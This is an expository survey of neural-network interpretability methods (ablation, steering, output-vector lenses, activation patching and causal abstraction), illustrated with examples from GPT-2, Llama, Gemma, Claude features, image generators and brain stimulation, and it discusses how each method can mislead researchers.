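*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that copy information between words, help it choose the right name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is normally 2.57 on its internal scale, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28.

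Eight backup heads account for the small effect of removing the original three. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times the combined damage from removing each one separately. When Gong and colleagues removed the original heads but held the backups they had identified at their normal outputs, the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, so the backups must change their outputs to compensate.

To find backups, the team measured how much more a head mattered once the original heads were gone:

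$$\text{score}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ without the originals}-\text{effect of removing }u\text{ with them}$$

This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for chance. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are missing.

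A network can compensate for the loss of a unit without a dormant part switching on. Suppose a face unit adds 10 points to a face score, and a later unit subtracts 60% of whatever the face unit adds. Removing the face unit eliminates its 10 points but also the 6-point subtraction, so the score falls by only 4, although the later unit follows the same rule as before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains compensation in general. They asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two units carried enough of the signal that giving them the values they had for the opposite answer removed more than half of the model's preference for the right one. The team then varied this signal in steps and measured how much later units supported the right answer:

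$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favours the right one. The constant "own" is the later unit's contribution when $\lambda$ is 0. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later unit counteracts the signal, and does so less as the signal weakens.

Of 81 units and combinations of units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden switch. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the team could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

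The other three heads may work through different mechanisms. The team selected the 81 cases because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the share that opposed the signal may not be typical.

On this account, an ablation correctly measures a unit's total effect on the score, including what later units do in response. In the face example, the total effect is 4 and the unit's direct contribution is 10. Researchers go wrong if they take the total effect for the direct contribution.

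### Damage from values that never occur

Ablation can also make an irrelevant unit look important. Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 for every picture, and a later unit adds that activation to its score and always subtracts 6. The first unit provides no information about the picture, but setting it to zero lowers the later unit's score by 6 every time, which could make the network miss every face. Setting it to its average instead changes nothing, because its average is also 6.

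A unit that does carry information can cause the same problem. The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows by how much. If $a$ is the unit's activation for one picture, $a'$ its activation for a matched picture of the opposite kind and $m$ the midpoint between them, then substituting a value $v$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

For the unit from the start of this section, $a$ is 8 for a face, $a'$ is 4 for a non-face and $m$ is 6. Setting the unit to zero gives $\lambda=12/(-4)=-3$. An ordinary non-face would give −1, so the ablation produces evidence against a face three times as strong as an ordinary non-face would. Setting the unit to 6 gives $\lambda=0$, as removing the information should.

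Averages and resampled values are safer, but they can still create combinations that never occur. If two units are always both at 8 or both at 4, setting one to an average of 6 or a resampled value of 4 while the other stays at 8 produces a pair that the later layers never received in training. Those layers' response may reveal little about how they normally use either unit.

### What to conclude from damage or its absence

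If removing a face unit doesn't change the measured result on a set of pictures, the network can produce that result on those pictures without the unit's normal activation, as long as everything else is intact. The network may still use the unit when it is present. In the example with two face units, the later unit adds both activations for every face, so it uses both even though either one would be enough.

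To make a stronger case that a network does not use a unit, researchers would need to find that switching it off has no effect on faces when they score them separately, when they remove other face units at the same time, and when they hold later components at their normal outputs. Sometimes they can tell whether a unit is used from its connections, without ablation, as with the 2012 face unit, which had no later layer to act on after training.

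If removing the unit causes damage, the output depends on its activation. To show that the network depends on the unit for information about faces, an experiment should find that the damage also appears when the activation is replaced with an average or resampled value, is greater for faces than for other pictures, and exceeds the damage from removing comparable units chosen at random.

Even then, the unit may detect something like a pair of dark spots, which faces share with other things. To test this, researchers would need to include objects such as power sockets among the other pictures and check whether the network also became worse at recognising those.

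## Turning a unit up, and what it adds to the output

Researchers can turn a unit up as well as switch it off. In steering, they raise or lower a unit's activation, or push a whole layer's activations along some direction, and observe how the output changes. This tests the unit's effect on the output, which can be quite different from what makes it fire.

The blurred face in the 2012 paper came from testing what makes a unit fire. Turning the unit up would have changed nothing else in the network, because no later layer received its activation.

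### The vector a unit adds

A language model keeps a running state for each token, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In most current models, a unit has two input vectors, $g$ and $v$, and one output vector, $w$. If the running state is $x$, the unit's activation $a$ and its contribution to the state are

$$a=\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution}=a\,w$$

The function $\sigma$ turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged, so $g$ works as a gate. When $g\cdot x$ is strongly negative, the unit adds almost nothing, whatever $v\cdot x$ is. Since $w$ is fixed, the unit can only add or subtract varying amounts of it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call this a "context-gated steering vector".

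A unit can also affect the output by subtracting $w$. If the gate gives 2 and $v\cdot x$ is −3, the activation is −6, and the unit adds −6$w$, which favours whatever $w$ points away from. The "John" unit that Shone and Dunlap found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct works this way. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of −$w$, which makes "John" more likely.

The prompts that have this effect are about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit does the same thing to the output in both cases, though someone who looked only at these inputs might well call it polysemantic.

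### How to read an output vector

The logit lens is a simple way to interpret an output vector. At its last step, a language model takes the dot product of its running state with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and a larger product makes that token more likely. If a unit's contribution reached this step unchanged, it would add $a\,(u_t\cdot w)$ to the token's score. The tokens with the largest $u_t\cdot w$ therefore give a rough description of what the unit promotes.

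But later layers may transform the contribution. Suppose the running state has two numbers, and the second is the score for "John". If a unit's output vector is (1, 0), the logit lens shows no connection with "John". Yet if a later layer adds twice the first number to the second, the contribution becomes (1, 2) and raises the score for "John" by 2.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how a small change in the running state at one layer changes the final state, and averages the result over many positions in text. This gives a matrix $J$, and the reading for token $t$ is

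$$u_t\cdot(J\,w)$$

In the example, $Jw$ is (1, 2), so the reading for "John" is 2, as it should be.

Averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If the later layer added twice the first number on half of all texts and subtracted it on the other half, the average effect on "John" would be zero, even though the unit affected every text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a related problem in which noise from some positions corrupts the average. Their improved version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations, then combines these into what is still one matrix per layer, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor readings.

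Shone and Dunlap treated the J-lens readings as hypotheses and tested them by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a unit's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The words "at once" limit what the 1% figure covers. A unit whose positive and negative activations promote unrelated things never promotes both at once, so it would not count. The figure is also weak evidence of how many different situations make a unit fire, as the "John" unit shows.

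Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, although those units generally represent concepts related to the fact. Turning one unit up or down may therefore have no visible effect even when the unit contributes to the answer.

### Input features and output features

The inputs that activate a unit may be a poor guide to how steering it changes the output, since the two can differ. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on sparse autoencoder features from two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google language model. They steered a feature by adding to it a multiple of the highest activation any feature had on the prompt, then let the model continue writing.

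Arad and colleagues first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a token from the list:

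$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}},\qquad P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is that token's rank among all tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Two of their features show the difference:

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
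| Moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher | A fluent sentence about a girl's hair |
| Strong steering | "school school school" | "hair hair hair" |

An input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate the "hair" feature most are not in its list of hair words. A feature that fires just before the word "hair", for example, would score 0.

By this test, the "primary" feature fails to steer the model towards its concept. But "school" naturally follows "primary", and the model wrote as if it had just read "primary". Later layers apparently used the feature as information about the text so far. Someone who expected the model to write "primary" would wrongly conclude that nothing used the feature.

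Someone could make the same mistake with face units by expecting one to produce a picture of a face when it is turned up. If the unit signals to the rest of a classifier that the input contains a face, turning it up should make the network behave as if it had been shown a face.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the reverse was true. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. The few features with two high scores often promoted words that go with the words that activate them. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

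Removing features with low output scores made steering more successful. At the strictest threshold, the average number of listed tokens in each short text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It rates whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores originally published with the benchmark for autoencoder features. The gain over their own run without the filter was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

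*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing features only by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour does not give the best steering. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap selected individual units by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These units steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

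### Two features for "green"

Even together, a feature's inputs and logit lens tokens can fail to reveal its effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both fire on the word "green" and in related contexts, both fired on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?", and both promote words related to green.

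Turning down one of the two features changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while turning down the other had no effect. The second feature mainly feeds later features for colour codes, such as the digits that specify a colour on a web page. When the researchers asked for the code for green, turning this feature down changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Its lack of effect on the first question showed only that the answer to that question didn't depend on the feature.

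To see whether connections help more generally, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when turned down. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

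| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Inputs that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those inputs and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those inputs and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers most often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, but using those inputs was hardly better than guessing here. The groups contained features that those inputs couldn't easily separate, so the same method would probably work better on features chosen at random. Even with all the information, the ranking was far from reliable.

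### Eyes and smiles in text drawings

Text can contain drawings, either as arrangements of characters (ASCII art) or as SVG code, which describes shapes and their positions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that some language-model features respond to parts of faces in such drawings. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature fired on the eyes of a smiley face in both formats and on written descriptions of eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed any comments that might identify the drawing or its parts.

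The feature fired on an @ sign only when the outline of the top of a head came first. In SVG code, it fired only when there was a circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the drawing, the activation disappeared. A similar feature for mouths sometimes misfired. In a drawing of a dog, it fired most strongly on a red collar after the researchers moved the lines for the mouth and tail away from the eyes.

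These features depend on more than a character's shape, but they also respond to superficial details. The eye feature's activation changed with the number of characters in each line, the colour of the circles and the size of the drawing.

The researchers steered a later model, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed it the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. Turning down a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown, and turning it down less produced a straight mouth. Turning up a "cat" feature added ears and whiskers, and turning up a "wrinkles" feature added wrinkles, while the drawing kept its overall style.

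The features that steered best were "motor" features, which promote words for a concept. Features that respond to the concept in the input were less effective, so the two experiments together don't show that a feature which recognises eyes also draws them. The "smile" feature does connect recognising and drawing to some extent, because it also fired just before the mouth in an ASCII face. Anthropic presents these as preliminary experiments and gives examples rather than success rates.

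### Units that add and remove objects

An image generator computes a unit's activation before it produces the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators that turn a list of random numbers into a picture of a scene. These generators are trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real photographs.

Researchers compared each unit's activation map with the objects in the finished picture, using the same kind of overlap score as Network Dissection. A generator for conference rooms, for instance, had separate units for people's heads and bodies. A high score here can't mean that the unit detects the object, because the unit activates before the picture exists. The unit may help produce the object, or it may only vary along with the units that do.

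To find out which, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a fixed value for the object. They measured the effect as

$$\delta=\bar s_{\text{on}}-\bar s_{\text{off}}$$

where $\bar s_{\text{on}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{off}}$ are the average amounts of the object, according to an automatic labelling program, with the units on and off.

Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people from the pictures of conference rooms. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that a network trained on conference rooms could hardly produce one without chairs.

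In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a similar generator for churches and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and parts of buildings appeared where the trees had been. The generator had apparently computed details of the buildings that the trees would normally hide.

Turning on 20 "door" units added doors that matched the building's style and angle. This worked well on top of a window but almost never in the sky or on a tree. Later layers therefore combined the door signal with its surroundings, which is better evidence that the network uses these units than if doors had appeared wherever the units were turned on.

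These units still weren't the only source of the objects. A threshold on one "window" unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated picture would contain a large window, but Bau and colleagues found that large windows often appeared without the unit firing, presumably because other units could also produce them.

### Electrical stimulation of face areas

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and they can also stimulate the tissue through them. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in one patient's fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and the faces he was looking at became distorted. Current disrupts normal activity as well as adding to it, so the stimulation may have been closer to switching the area off than to turning it up.

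Schalk and colleagues reported a clearer case in 2017. When they stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, he saw an illusory face on whatever object he was looking at. Stimulating nearby colour-selective sites made him see rainbows instead, so the faces were not a general effect of current in that part of the brain.

Apart from the added faces and rainbows, the objects looked the same to the patient, even though researchers can often decode information about other objects from face-selective areas. Schalk and colleagues warn against assuming that the brain uses everything an observer can decode from it.

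Each experiment involved a single patient, and an electrode affects far more than one neuron. The experiments show that activity in these areas can change or produce the experience of a face, but not how much any individual face cell contributes or whether the cells normally fire in a pattern like the one the current caused.

### When a unit is turned up too far

Turning a unit up far enough can produce effects that the unit never has in normal operation. So even if turning up a unit makes a network produce faces, the network may not normally use that unit for faces.

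Imagine a generator that draws a face whenever a score exceeds 2. Only a face unit and a lamp unit contribute to this score.

| | Highest normal activation | Weight in the face score | Highest normal contribution | Contribution at an activation of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face unit | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 18 |
| Lamp unit | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Either unit alone produces a face when its activation is set to 30, but only the face unit does so within its normal range. The lamp unit's small weight might come from chance or from shapes that lamps and faces share.

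Strong pushes can have strange effects. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 units in Qwen3-8B, an open language model, along its output vector in both directions and then asked the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI; pushing one unit, for example, made it answer, "I am a smallpox virus."

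These pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the model's running state. A push of this size at right angles to the original state accounts for about 61% of the squared length of the result, so later layers receive mostly one unit's output vector. When a reply was incoherent, the experimenters tried weaker pushes, down to half the typical length, and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. This is a good way to find surprising effects, but it doesn't show what the units do at their usual activations.

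Replies could also change for reasons unrelated to the unit. Under strong pushes, about a third changed when the only difference was how the computer grouped the prompts for processing. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the experimenters reran the prompts in different groupings.

### Comparing with random directions

A push in any direction may also change the output just by disturbing the network. In a generator trained only on portraits, almost any push that changes the picture will change a face. Researchers therefore need to compare a unit's effect with that of random pushes of the same length. If turning up a unit adds faces to 30 of 100 pictures and random pushes add faces to 25, at most a small part of the effect comes from that unit's output vector.

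Bau and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind when they tried to improve a generator's pictures. They identified 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws and switched them off. People preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time. When the team switched off 20 random units instead, people preferred the new pictures 49.9% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. The improvement therefore depended on which units the team switched off.

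Comparing a vector with random directions tests whether that vector matters in a trained network, but not whether the analysis produces spurious explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even methods that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations when its weights are random. A search for units that control faces therefore also needs a comparison with networks that have random weights.

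### An effect that never occurs naturally

Turning a unit up can produce a face even if the unit never causes one in normal operation. This can happen even when the activation is one the unit often has and its effect on faces is specific compared with that of random directions. Suppose a unit fires only when a generator is drawing a clock. It adds 3 to the face score, but a second unit subtracts 3 whenever a clock is present, so together they never produce a face. If someone turns on the first unit in a picture without a clock, the second stays off and a face appears.

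To rule this out, researchers need to examine the pictures in which the unit fires on its own. If the unit normally helps produce faces, it should be active while the network produces them, and turning it down then should make faces rarer or different. The tree units in the church generator pass a similar test for trees. The "smile" feature meets part of this standard, because it fired just before the mouth in a finished drawing, and turning it down during a new drawing changed the mouth.

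In a network that recognises faces, the test is whether turning up a face unit makes the network process other pictures as if they contained faces. This might change where the network locates a body or which candidate names it produces. If turning the unit up only makes the network more likely to output "face", the unit could be tied to the word or label rather than to anything about the picture. Researchers have to choose how far to turn the unit up, unless they copy its activation from a picture of a real face.

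## Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can copy a unit's activation from another input instead of choosing a value. This allows a more specific test, because they can predict how the network should answer if the activation means what they think. They call this method activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the two terms as synonyms, although some papers also count ablation and steering as patching.

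The test has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer, including a variable such as "face present", and name the unit that is supposed to hold that variable.
2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the unit's activation on the source.
3. Run the network on the base again, but give the unit its activation from the source. Later layers compute from that value as usual.
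4. Check whether the answer is the one the hypothesis predicts when the variable has its source value and everything else comes from the base.

### Do both pictures contain a face?

Suppose a network takes two pictures as input and outputs "yes" if both contain a face. The hypothesis is that it first checks the left and right pictures separately for a face, then combines the two results.

Three units are candidates for "face on the right". Unit R has an activation of 1 if the right-hand picture contains a face and 0 otherwise. Unit D has the same activations, but all its output weights are zero. Unit B comes later in the network and has an activation of 1 only if both pictures contain a face. The network answers "yes" when B is 1.

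| Base (left, right) | Source (left, right) | Predicted answer | After swapping R | After swapping B | After swapping D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, chair | Chair, face | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Face, face | Face, chair | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chair, chair | Face, face | No | No | Yes | No |
| Face, face | Chair, another face | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The network normally answers "no" to both inputs in the top row. It can answer "yes" only by combining a face on the left from one run with a face on the right from the other, so a unit can't pass the test by carrying over the source's answer.

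The third swap should leave the answer at "no", because the left-hand picture still shows a chair. B fails this test because it holds the final answer rather than the variable in the hypothesis. Ablation would not distinguish R from B, since setting either to zero changes "yes" to "no" when both pictures show faces.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. R scores 100%, B 25% and D 50%, even though D has no effect on the answer. A unit with no effect passes every swap that should leave the answer unchanged, so its score depends on what proportion of the test's swaps are of that kind. It is safer to score those swaps separately from the ones that should change the answer.

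An overall score can also hide where a hypothesis fails. If four fifths of the test pictures are photographs and the rest are drawings, a hypothesis that is right about every photograph and wrong about every drawing scores 80%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the inputs into regions where the hypothesis predicts the results of the swaps well and regions where it doesn't.

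*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes trained networks with a unit like D. In each picture of three handwritten digits, the size of one digit determines which of the other two the network should judge. In ten of the 50 networks, one unit's activation indicates the size of the deciding digit, but the output does not depend on that unit. The same information reaches the output by another route.

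### Causal abstraction

The test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. In plain words, a hypothesis is a causal abstraction of a network if changing something inside the network has the same result as making the corresponding change in the hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

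$L$ is the network and $H$ is the hypothesis. $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the hypothesis. The function $\tau$ translates activations into the hypothesis's variables. In the top row of the table, the input shows a face and a chair, $i$ sets R's activation to 1, and $\omega(i)$ sets "face on the right" to true. The network and the hypothesis then both give "yes".

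This test is stronger than ablation or steering partly because it inserts a value that the network actually produces, while setting an activation to zero or pushing it far may not. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that the model itself produces.

Swapping also tests a more specific prediction than ablation does, because the swap should produce a particular answer. After an ablation, researchers usually look for some loss of performance, which many kinds of damage could cause. In an example from *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model sees a picture that stands for Canada and correctly names the capital as Ottawa. If researchers replace the model's internal signal for Canada with the one for Australia, the answer should become "Canberra", which general disruption would be unlikely to produce.

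Like a resampled value in ablation, the inserted value may combine with the other activations in a way that never occurs in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such states. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers, but others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

### When a swap has no effect

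A swap can also fail because researchers chose the wrong token positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, using pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one. Swapping activations at only the last token, the usual choice in language models, left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged. Swapping them across the whole sequence gave very different results. Swapping only the text tokens' activations changed at most 2% of answers, so those tokens contributed almost nothing to the effect.

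Even the tokens covering an object may not hold information about it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how a model keeps track of which of two coloured squares is on the left. Swapping the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer. After swapping whole strips of the picture, the researchers concluded that the information is spread over the background tokens. In Huang and Chang's counting network, swapping an object's token in the middle layers did change the count, even though probes could barely read the count there.

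A face unit that fails the test may therefore be one of many units that share the signal. To test for this, researchers can swap several units together, or swap only what a layer's activations have in common along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations for the base and the source, the new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

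Distributed alignment search trains $v$ so that the network's answers after swapping match the hypothesis. It can find variables that no single unit holds. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects within each pair match. Earlier attempts to match individual units to the steps of the hypothesis failed, but rotating the layer's activations before matching them revealed the expected structure.

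### A pathway that is normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a direction can give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output through three units:

| Unit | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | $x$ | 1 |

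Only unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but never varies.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the output. But swapping along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 produces activations of (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The direction passes the test even though neither of its units contributes to the output in an ordinary run, because the swap adds half of unit 1's difference between the inputs to unit 2.

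Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model must predict that the drink goes to Mary, not John. They swapped activations between sentences that introduced the two names in opposite orders, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. They focused on an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

| What they swapped in that layer | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that became wrong |
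|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| A learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that later layers ignore | 0% | 0% |

A reduction of 100% would leave no preference on average, and a negative figure means the preference grew. The learned direction had a large effect only when it included a part that can't affect the output by itself, as in the three-unit network. A direction learned in the model's running state worked much better, reducing the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that can't affect the output by itself, so Makelov and colleagues accept that the method can find a real signal.

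In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), some of the developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to unit 3, which actually carries the number. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the second changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject unit 3 as well. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine signal will often lie partly in those directions.

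Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the axes used to describe the layer can swap the directions' roles. They consider this much less plausible in a real model, where the rotated description would have to mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they think a swap that changes 4.2% of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components that each shifted the preference by half would together change the answer. But neither interpretation gives much reason to think GPT-2 normally gets the order of the names from this layer, because swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model choose the right name.

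Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison with the whole layer into a general check. They prove that if researchers split a layer's activations into parts at right angles to one another, then to a first approximation

$$\text{effect of the whole}\approx\text{effect of the part}+\text{effect of the rest}$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the approximation holds for the GPT-2 figures, the rest of the layer moves the preference back by about 55 percentage points.

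Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping activations along a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the entire state does, because training rewards larger effects. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on judging film reviews. Just before the output, swapping along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. Most of the excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of swapping the entire state rather than to maximize its own. A learned "face" direction with an unusually large effect would therefore be no better evidence than one that matched the effect of swapping the entire state.

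Swapping one unit's activation is less exposed to this problem, because it can't transfer a difference from one unit to another.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers can also look for variables that don't lie along straight directions. They apply a reversible mapping to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers, and reverse the mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, and that for each possible output, some set of activations in that layer can produce it.

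The mapping can then work like a lookup table. Each pair of pictures produces its own list of activations, so the table can give each list a label, such as "face on the left, no face on the right". When a swap changes the label, the table supplies a list of activations that makes the network give the predicted answer. The network can therefore give that answer even if it never computed either variable.

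Sutter and colleagues trained such mappings on Pythia language models for a version of the name task. The mappings reached nearly perfect accuracy on models with random weights, and matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task. In a separate network that compared pairs of inputs, the most complex mapping scored over 80% before the network had been trained. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

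One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and some may not. Sutter and colleagues also suggest reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the mapping.

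Another remedy is to test the mapping on new inputs. The complex mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that did not appear in training. Geiger and colleagues make this kind of generalisation central to their reply. They accept that a complicated mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but say that this may explain little, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, a child who uses a general comparison to judge whether two faces have the same expression should also be able to compare arrows.

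### Linear mappings can fail too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues weakened the first remedy in *Parasite Features* (November 2026). They invented a grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs ("the woman next to the counter are"). There is no reason to expect the language model Pythia-1b to follow this rule. Yet they could control the verb by swapping the subject's gender, using a mapping made of a rotation and a linear change to just two dimensions.

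The mapping joined a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that changes whether the verb is singular or plural. Both directions may have normal uses, unlike the inactive pathway in the three-unit network. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a linear mapping exists whenever the inputs are far enough apart along the first direction and the second reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

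The method can also produce a false result for a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, and researchers had suggested that it uses a variable for carrying the one. With the same kind of mapping, Sutter and colleagues could insert "no carry" from another sum and change the answer to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. But removing the two dimensions that the mapping used only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated, but the result suggests that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add.

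They also looked at where ordinary inputs lie in the two dimensions. For a real feature (whether the subject is singular or plural in normal English), singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the invented rule, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. This comparison gives researchers a way besides ablation to check a learned mapping.

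### What a full test of a face unit would include

The network would need layers after the face unit and a task that depends on faces, such as the question about two pictures. Researchers would choose the unit using one set of pictures, write down the predicted answer for every swap, and test those predictions on another set. Swapping the unit's activation directly would avoid the need for a learned mapping and most of its problems.

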